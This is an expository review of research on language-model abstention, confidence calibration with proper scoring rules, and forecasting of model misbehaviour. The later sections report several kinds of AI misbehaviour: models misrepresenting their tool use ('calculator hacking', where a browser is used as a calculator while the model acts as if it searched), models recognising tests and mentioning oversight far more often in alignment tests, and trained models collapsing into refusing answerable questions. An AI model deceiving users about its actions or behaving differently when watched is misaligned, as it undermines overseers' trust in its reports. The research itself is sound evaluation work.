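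The way a prompt describes the payoffs also matters. *I-CALM* (2026) changed only the prompt, which described the payoffs and encouraged humility and truthfulness. Moon reports that the models in *I-CALM* responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues' rule also rewards abstaining, but Moon found that changing the size of the reward had almost no effect on small models. Moon suggests that the two findings are consistent if models respond to whether abstaining is rewarded but respond little to the size of the reward.

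No study has yet varied model size, wording and question type together. The evidence suggests that wording strongly affects how often models abstain, and that more capable models respond at least somewhat to the threshold. No model has been shown to reliably set its cut-off where the scoring rule requires.

### Questions without an answer

On all the tests described so far, a model that knows enough should never abstain. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) instead measures whether models decline questions that can't be answered. One question of this type, from an older test, says that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing and asks which of them planted the bomb. The correct reply is that the information given isn't enough to tell.

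The main finding of AbstentionBench is that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before replying, fail on unanswerable questions. According to *UtilityBench* (2026), later work found that these models can struggle to abstain even when they have recognised the flaw in a question. This differs from overconfidence about a fact, because the model has already found the reason to decline and answers anyway.

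The threshold doesn't matter on such questions, because answering is the wrong choice at any t above zero. So a good result on AbstentionBench wouldn't show that a model can compare a 70% chance of being right with a 75% threshold, and a model that does this well might still fail to detect a false premise. A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions also means little without the rate on answerable ones. For example, Moon's added line would look very successful on a test containing only questions that should be declined.

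### When nobody states a threshold

The main objection to testing models with a stated threshold is that people rarely state one in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues reply that without a stated rule, the model lacks information about how the scorer values errors. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with every threshold between 0 and 1. Students guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know which situation they are in, and a stated rule gives a model the same information.

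The reply justifies stating the rules in benchmarks, where it is unfair to penalise a model for misjudging a hidden rule. It does not show whether a model that obeys stated thresholds would choose sensible ones in ordinary use, where it has to judge for itself how much harm an error would do.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated rules could measure this ability if each question had a penalty suited to its context. Setting these penalties is difficult. *UtilityBench* notes that an existing measure for selective answering allows different penalties for different errors but assumes that somebody has already worked them out.

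A company that offers a model to the public could also write the threshold into its own instructions, so that users don't have to think about it. *I-CALM* studies this kind of use. The company would then have to test the exact prompt it plans to use, including the parts unrelated to abstaining, because a request for short replies undid the caution that Moon had trained into OLMo 3.

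## Training models to report confidence or abstain

Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. In reinforcement learning, a developer instead scores the model's own replies and adjusts the model to make replies with better scores more likely. Any of the scores for confidence or abstention can serve as the reward.

### From a score to a reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model replies to each question several times. The training program scores every reply and subtracts the group's average score to get the reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

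Suppose a model gives four forecasts for an event that then happens.

| Forecast | Brier reward | Advantage | Logarithmic reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.33 | −3.91 | −1.88 |
| 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.18 | −2.30 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.49 | +0.14 | −1.20 | +0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.38 | −0.69 | +1.33 |

Both rewards push the model towards 0.5 on this question, even if the true probability was 0.1. But if similar events happen only one time in ten, the other nine questions push its estimate back down, so over many questions a proper score gives the highest average reward for the honest probability.

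### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which ignores confidence. Damani and colleagues compared this reward with correctness minus the Brier penalty, under which a model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer.

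They then tested the models on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, new | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
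| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the scores of the model trained for correctness alone look like those of a model that claims to be certain of every answer. It was wrong 37% of the time, its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.50. The researchers had not asked it for a confidence during training, so it was never rewarded for stating a sensible one.

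The Brier penalty removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved discrimination less. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.235, and the trained model got 0.21.

On new tasks, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, whereas training with the Brier penalty roughly halved the original calibration error. The remaining error of 0.21 is large, since it means stated confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average. When the model gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts, its confidences in them also tended to add up to more than 1.

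A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The Brier penalty lowered calibration error on familiar problems from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. The separate classifier was equally well calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the trained model. The trained model matched the classifier when the researchers trained it on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before applying the penalty, but its accuracy on other subjects then dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

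Damani and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from their reward or from their prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. On the paragraph questions, adding this reasoning to the model trained for correctness lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with their reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

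### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

A forecaster is given the claim to judge, so a proper score can serve as the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B under five such scores. They trained it on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The model saw only news from before the forecast date. The test covered 965 other questions, with five forecasts for each.

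Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they tried three other rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two are weighted mixtures of abstention tests. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts more than 99% of it on thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
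| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have a Brier score of 0.204.

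All five rules are strictly proper, but these models had incomplete information and only 200 rounds of training on 32 questions each, so they could reduce some errors but not all. The rule determines which errors reduce the reward most. In the example with four forecasts, the Brier reward pushes the model away from 0.1 more than half as strongly as from 0.02, while the logarithmic reward pushes it away from 0.1 only about a seventh as strongly as from 0.02.

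The Beta(8,8) reward is practically the same for probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, so training with it hardly teaches the model to tell them apart. This may explain the model's poor calibration on a set where most events didn't happen.

Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate where the gains came from. With both the Brier and the logarithmic reward, the largest part came from removing a systematic bias, worth about 6% of the untrained model's Brier score. Added information about which events would happen contributed 3.7% with the Brier reward and 1.3% with the logarithmic reward. Reduced random variation between forecasts contributed 0.4% and 2.6%, respectively.

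Recalibrating the original model's forecasts might have removed much of the bias without any reinforcement learning. The experiment compared the trained models only with the unmodified one, so it doesn't show how much training adds beyond recalibration. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate form of recalibration in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. Their calibrator, a language model with 1 billion parameters, reads a question and another model's forecast, then corrects the forecast. It learned from past outcomes and from how much human forecasters had disagreed. On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, its corrected forecasts were generally more accurate than those of models fine-tuned for forecasting. It also improved the fine-tuned models' forecasts, so a developer can use both methods.

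The ranking of the five rules is weak evidence because each row of the table comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three more models with each of the two main rewards, the logarithmic reward did slightly better even on the Brier score, averaging 0.1651 against 0.1662. Individual Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than that of the first four trained models in the table. The logarithmic reward again gave better average calibration, and the difference in information and random variation also reappeared.

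The models' replies also ranged from about 360 tokens (short pieces of text) under the spherical rule to 2,700 under Beta(8,8), so the models used different amounts of computation. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that such training works, but no obvious interest in which rule performs best.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

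Terven and colleagues compared two ways of making a model abstain. One trains the model to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". The other leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate step to decide which of its answers to show. They tested both on Qwen3-14B with short factual questions, scoring 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

They ran four versions of reinforcement learning, three times each, on 504 TriviaQA questions. The versions differed in whether the program averaged rewards over four or eight replies, and in whether each question came with one threshold or all three (0.6, 0.75 and 0.9). In the fourth version, the prompts stated all three thresholds but the reward always used 0.75. If the model learns from a reward that follows the stated threshold, versions with that reward should do better than this one.

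The recalibrated filter worked like Moon's external threshold. It showed the unchanged model's answer only if the model's confidence in it, recalibrated on 500 other questions, exceeded t. A "learned selector" worked the same way, but the researchers had first trained it on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong.

The main tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which did not appear in the reinforcement learning. They covered 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. These results are averages over both thresholds.

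| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Share of answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, told t | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Trained, reward follows t (all thresholds) | 0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Trained, reward fixed at 0.75 | −0.027 | 46% | 31% | −0.077 |
| Recalibrated filter | 0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 31% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
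| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector showed more answers than the recalibrated filter, and fewer of them were wrong. Its advantage on TriviaQA was 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026) and appeared in all three runs. Merely recalibrating the original probabilities with the same 8,000 marked answers gave no improvement, so the selector must have learned something new about which answers to trust.

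At t = 0.65, both methods showed about 40% of their answers, but 16% of the selector's shown answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the filter's. At t = 0.85, the filter showed only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21%, of which 11% were wrong.

All the versions of reinforcement learning greatly improved on the original model, but none of the planned comparisons between them was conclusive. Making the reward follow the threshold raised the average score by 0.036 (99% interval −0.022 to 0.084), but lowered the score in one of the three runs. A smaller test used the same 200 TriviaQA questions at six thresholds.

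| Threshold | Coverage, trained model | Score, trained model | Coverage, selector | Score, selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.039 | 46% | 0.109 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 0.026 | 42% | 0.088 |
| 0.75 | 30% | −0.008 | 34% | 0.047 |
| 0.85 | 29% | −0.033 | 19% | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 27% | −0.037 | 10% | 0.009 |
| 0.95 | 25% | −0.048 | 1% | 0.001 |

The trained model, whose reward depended on the threshold, learned to be cautious but did not adjust its caution as the threshold changed. At every threshold, between 72% and 76% of its answers were correct, so it scored better than always abstaining only when the threshold was below its accuracy.

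Subtracting the group average may be part of the reason. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right three times. At t = 0.6, the reward is 0.4 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one, with an average of −0.225. At t = 0.9, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, with an average of −0.525. Subtracting the average gives the same advantages in both cases, 0.625 for a right answer and −0.375 for a wrong one. The threshold affects training only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues point this out but don't claim that it explains the differences between runs.

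On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. But its probabilities came from TriviaQA, and too many of the answers it showed were wrong.

Label noise also affects these scores, because the grader accepted only exact matches to a listed answer. In a check of 150 replies, a reviewer assisted by ChatGPT judged that 40 replies marked wrong were correct. The sample wasn't random, so this doesn't give an overall error rate. Correcting the checked replies left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and moved its NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector beats abstaining.

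The comparison doesn't settle whether filters are better than reinforcement learning in general. The selector trained on four times as many questions, although its three runs took 1.9 hours in total and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7. More training might change the result. But a developer with one small computer and a supply of graded answers would do better with the selector.

### Collapse into constant abstention

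Error penalties in training can also produce a model that never answers. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1. A model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 60. It should answer only the first 40, for an expected total of 24 points. If it answers all 100, its expected total is -84. Answering less often across all questions raises its score straight away, while learning which questions to answer takes longer, so the model may stop answering before it learns the difference.

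Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse why training doesn't correct this. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. Training adjusts a through an underlying number v, where a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and the strength of the adjustment is

a(1 − a) × (expected points from answering).

The first factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01, where the model barely changes even on a question it would get right. Because such a model almost never answers, it also rarely receives the score for a correct answer during training.

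Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. This should prevent such extremes, but Che and colleagues show that the corrective effect of the usual penalty contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average and that the questions share the settings that control willingness to answer. With a separate setting for each question, the model would learn the right decision for each. The proof doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals depend on the same parameters, so the experiments are important. Within ten training steps, the models in these experiments stopped answering questions that they could still solve. A model with 7 billion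 parameters later began answering again, but the researchers ran this test only once.

Some training programs also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which can cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers. If seven of eight replies are abstentions, which score 0, and one is an answer with reward r, the average reward is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8. The answer's advantage is then √7 (about 2.65) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, so a penalty of 9 discourages answering no more than a penalty of 1 does. Once answers are rare, the model is in effect trained to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5, whatever threshold the designer chose.

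*KARL* (2026) also reports a collapse into abstention, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining had the higher reward in those groups. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a small model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers eventually abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps, but only 10% after 300.

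Training doesn't necessarily make a model collapse into always abstaining, even when answering every question would lose points. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, the original Qwen3-14B would have lost points by answering every trivia question, but its trained versions still answered between 28% and 46% of them on average.

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model must always answer and state a confidence, the reward is correctness plus a strictly proper score, and a program applies the threshold for abstaining afterwards. Under the Brier score, training pushes the stated confidence c in proportion to p − c, where p is the model's true chance of being right. That push doesn't vanish at c = 0, so the model can recover from excessive caution. In their experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The reward is essentially the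 one Damani and colleagues used.

### One penalty per model, or one confidence for every penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* instead trains a separate model for each penalty. Leading models had almost never abstained when a prompt stated a penalty, even one of 100, so the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics with penalties from 0 to 10. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the reported percentages, show how three of these models would score under different penalties.

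| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each model does best under the penalty it was trained for. Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halves the errors and lowers the share of right answers by only one percentage point. Training with a penalty of 10 removes more errors, but the model then leaves about a third of the problems unanswered.

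*TIAR* (2026) starts from the popular rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It proposes varying the reward for abstaining from 1, when every attempt at a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. This gives the model a stronger reason to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones. But the threshold for answering is still a success rate of 0.5, because at that rate attempting and abstaining both earn zero on average.

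A single model that adjusted to the penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* tried to train one by varying the penalty from question to question. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points between the separate models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 scored slightly better, which suggests that the changing penalty acted largely as noise during training. Terven and colleagues' trained models also responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

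A user can also combine the specialists by asking the most cautious model first and passing the question to the next model whenever one abstains. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models got 90% right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91%. But the last model in the chain answers every question it receives, so the chain lost most of the specialists' caution, and 10% of its final answers were wrong.

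The alternative is to train one model to state its confidence and compare it with whatever threshold applies. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this too, using a version of Damani and colleagues' method. The two approaches did equally well when errors weren't penalised, and the specialists scored higher when they were, especially when the penalty was large. The researchers were comparing their own method with their version of a rival's, so the size of this advantage needs independent confirmation. The advantage is plausible, though, because the score at a high threshold depends on a narrow part of the confidence scale. At t = 0.9, a model that states 0.95 when it is right 85% of the time will lose points on those answers, even if its other confidences are accurate. A specialist may also learn when to give up on a problem before it has a candidate answer to judge.

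But a developer can recalibrate a stated confidence and apply any user's threshold to it, whereas specialists need a separate training run for each penalty and may collapse at the highest penalties. For a product with many kinds of users, the better default is therefore to train the model to state its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. A specialist makes more sense when the penalty is known, high and the same for everyone, and the developer can check that the model still answers the questions it can get right.

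## Forecasts of how an AI model will behave

When a model states its confidence in an answer, it makes a forecast about that one answer. Developers, customers and regulators also want forecasts of how a model will act across many conversations, preferably before its release. A behaviour claim is a statement of what an AI model will do, or how often, under described conditions. These claims come in four types.

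| Subject of the claim | Example | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input | Asked this question again, the model will give the same answer | More runs on that question |
| Frequency over a set of inputs | The model will invent a source in 2% of its replies to legal questions | The share in a sample of those replies |
| Whether a rare event ever happens | At least one reply next year will help someone make a nerve agent | A confirmed case, or a thorough search that finds none |
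| A capability threshold | The model will solve half the problems in a named test by December | Its result under agreed test conditions |

### Turning a vague claim into a forecast

Nobody can score the claim "the new model rarely misleads users about its tools". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a specific behaviour of this kind that first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They call this calculator hacking. A scorable claim about it could read:

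"The sample is 100,000 replies, chosen at random from those that version 3.1 gives to users in the four weeks after its release, with one reply per conversation. We give a probability of 0.3 that the grading program we froze on 1 May will flag more than 20 of them for calculator hacking."

The model version given in a forecast has to include the developer's standing instructions, because changing these can change the model's behaviour. The dates the forecast covers also matter, because Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's period of use than between one model and the next.

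Once these details are fixed, much of ordinary forecasting practice applies. The Brier and logarithmic scores work as they do for rain forecasts, the previous model's record provides a base rate, and the questioner can write the resolution rule in advance, as organisers of forecasting tournaments do.

A tester can run a model thousands of times, whereas a volcano produces only one outcome a year. But repeating the same prompts is less informative than running different ones. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. A tester who runs 100 random prompts ten times each has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead runs 1,000 different prompts once each, the chance is 37%. Errors on similar prompts are also correlated, so the number of runs overstates the amount of evidence.

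The measured failure rate also depends partly on the choice of inputs. A tester who picks prompts that caused trouble before will find more failures than one who samples ordinary conversations. Both rates may be correct, but a forecast of one can't be scored against the other.

### Predicting a model's next run

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models to forecast what another model would do on a single input. The forecaster receives the prompt, written reasoning and answer from one run. It then predicts either how often the model would repeat its answer if asked again, or how much removing a given part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer.

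To get the true values, the researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt, and ten more times on each shortened version for the second target. The rerun score for each run was the share of the other nine runs that gave the same answer, so if seven of the ten runs agreed, each of those seven scored 6/9. The researchers started the forecasters from a copy of the model whose behaviour they wanted to predict, and trained them on logic puzzles, mathematical word problems and factual claims.

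The forecasters were compared with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training. The figures are rank correlations for the main target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained forecaster | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

On reruns, the trained forecaster had a large lead over Claude of 0.26 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.36). On the second target, its lead over Claude was only 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07), although the gaps were wider for a smaller target model, Qwen3.5-2B. The rerun results also varied by dataset. Claude did slightly better on the factual claims, and no forecaster did well on the word problems, where the trained forecaster's correlation was 0.14.

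Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information that ordinary reading misses. Their comparisons support this better for reruns than for the effect of removing part of the prompt. Hiding the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32 for reruns, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for the effect of removing part of the prompt.

Rank correlation measures whether a forecaster puts cases in the right order, so it doesn't test calibration. Suppose three answers would recur on 90%, 60% and 30% of reruns. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get a perfect rank correlation of 1, but so do forecasts of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which the researchers also report, is 1 for both sets too. Yet someone who sends answers to a human reviewer as unstable when the forecast is below 0.5 would send only the third answer using the first set, and all three using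 the second. The researchers trained the rerun forecaster on squared error, which rewards calibration, so its forecasts may be reasonably calibrated. They could check this with the data they already have.

A forecaster also needs training on the kind of question it will be tested on. When the researchers trained the forecaster on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its rerun correlations were between 0.01 and 0.24. Further training on the third dataset raised them to between 0.19 and 0.54.

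### Forecasting rates in ordinary use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

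The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after GPT-5.4's release. Because the same grader produced the forecast and the outcome, agreement between the two doesn't show that the grader was right.

In a comparison covering several GPT-5 models, the simulation beat OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For categories that both methods covered and whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

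A simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that had changed less. As in other kinds of forecasting, a base rate is hard to improve on when little changes. But a developer mainly needs warning of the larger changes, which the simulation did help to predict.

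The largest error was on calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, which better engineering might remove. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Using real conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. When asked to classify records of its own runs, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. This shows that the model could distinguish traditional tests from real conversations when asked, but not that it behaved differently as a result. In two groups of alignment tests, however, the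 model's reasoning mentioned the oversight process in 62% and 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in ordinary use.

Researchers outside a company don't have its private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check a claim that a rate has fallen by a third.

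### Scoring very small probabilities

The Brier score hardly registers errors about rare events. Suppose a model misbehaves in one reply in 1,000, so the true rate is 0.001. A forecaster who reports 0.01 instead adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty. The expected loss on the logarithmic score is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) = −0.0023 + 0.0090 = 0.0067.

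| Report when the true rate is 0.001 | Added Brier penalty | Loss on the logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000001 | unlimited |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

Reporting this risk as 0.01 instead of 0.001 adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, the same as reporting 0.509 for a fair coin. On the logarithmic score, the exaggeration adds about 40 times as much as the error about the coin. This penalty is small for one reply, but over 1,000 independent replies it comes to 6.7, which means that the outcomes are roughly 800 times as probable under the report of 0.001 as under the report of 0.01.

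The logarithmic score has a drawback for safety work: its penalty for overstating a risk tenfold is nearly five times its penalty for understating it tenfold. A developer who worries more about false reassurance may want understatement to carry the heavier penalty. Since every proper score is a mixture of threshold tests, the developer can choose a score that puts more weight on very low thresholds.

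For their main statistical tests, Williams and colleagues used the likelihood of the observed counts, which amounts to the logarithmic score. This choice matters because the forecasting error on calculator hacking, over 100,000 replies, carries a penalty of about 73 points on the logarithmic score but only 0.011 on the Brier score.

A questioner can also ask about a batch of replies instead of a single one. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent replies is 63% if the failure rate is 0.001 and 99.996% if it is 0.01. A forecaster who believes one of these rates when the other is true now adds 0.135 to the expected Brier penalty. But each batch gives only one outcome, so the questioner needs several batches to learn much.

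### Extrapolating to behaviour nobody has seen

A model that produces no failures in 1,000 independent test replies could easily have a true failure rate of 0.001, because a model with that rate would pass the test 37% of the time. At that rate, it would fail about a million times in a billion replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still have a small probability of complying. They estimate this probability for every prompt and extrapolate the trend in the ten highest values to larger numbers of prompts.

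They fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts, where p is the highest probability expected among that many prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The exponent of 10 has gone from −6 to −4, so the fraction is 2/3. For 10,000 prompts, the exponent should then be −2.67, which is a probability of about 0.002. For 100,000 prompts, the probability should be about 0.017.

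The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time. This is helpful if underestimates are the more dangerous error, but it also means the forecasts were biased upwards.

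An error within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that never occurred in testing, but it is still too large for many decisions. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. They did not test extrapolations beyond a factor of 1,000, and forecasting a year of public use from a test can require a far larger one.

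Simulating a deployment can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%.

### Predicting what training will do

A developer may want a forecast before the model exists. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would make a model worse in a particular way, such as by making it more inclined to flatter users. Under their resolution rule, the model counts as worse only if its share of bad answers to 200 multiple-choice questions rises significantly and by more than harmless training would shift it.

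The test set had 426 forecasting questions about five models and several sets of training data that the trained forecasters hadn't seen. About 22% resolved as yes. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers' own system did much better, with an area under the curve of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. In this system, a language model reads the training data and rates how strongly the data would push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with the base rate for that kind of failure and the behaviour of the model being tested before it was fine-tuned.

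When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same ratings and rates and asked it to combine them, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206. Reporting 0.22 for every question would have scored about 0.172. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were therefore useful for identifying which cases were dangerous, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant, an error that rank correlation can't reveal.

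The 426 questions are also weaker evidence than 426 independent questions would be, because many share the same model or training data, and the training data explained more of the results than any other factor. The resolution rule also matters. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the models usually gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

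### Models predicting their own behaviour

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All of the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

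Later work found the same bias. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of computing tasks and estimated their chances of success before starting. The average estimate exceeded the success rate by 13 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but not by enough. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini was overconfident even after finishing its attempts, estimating its success rate at 77% when it was 22%. In the same study, telling the models to look for bugs in their work usually gave the best calibration.

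Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions about which tasks to take on were roughly rational given their own estimates. Correcting those estimates could therefore be enough to improve the decisions. In the tests of stated thresholds, by contrast, models often failed to act on their confidence.

Training can improve a model's forecasts of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a model for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task, and its early forecasts became more useful without lowering its success rate. The improvement came from recognising tasks on which the model tended to fail. The paper didn't establish that the model could tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

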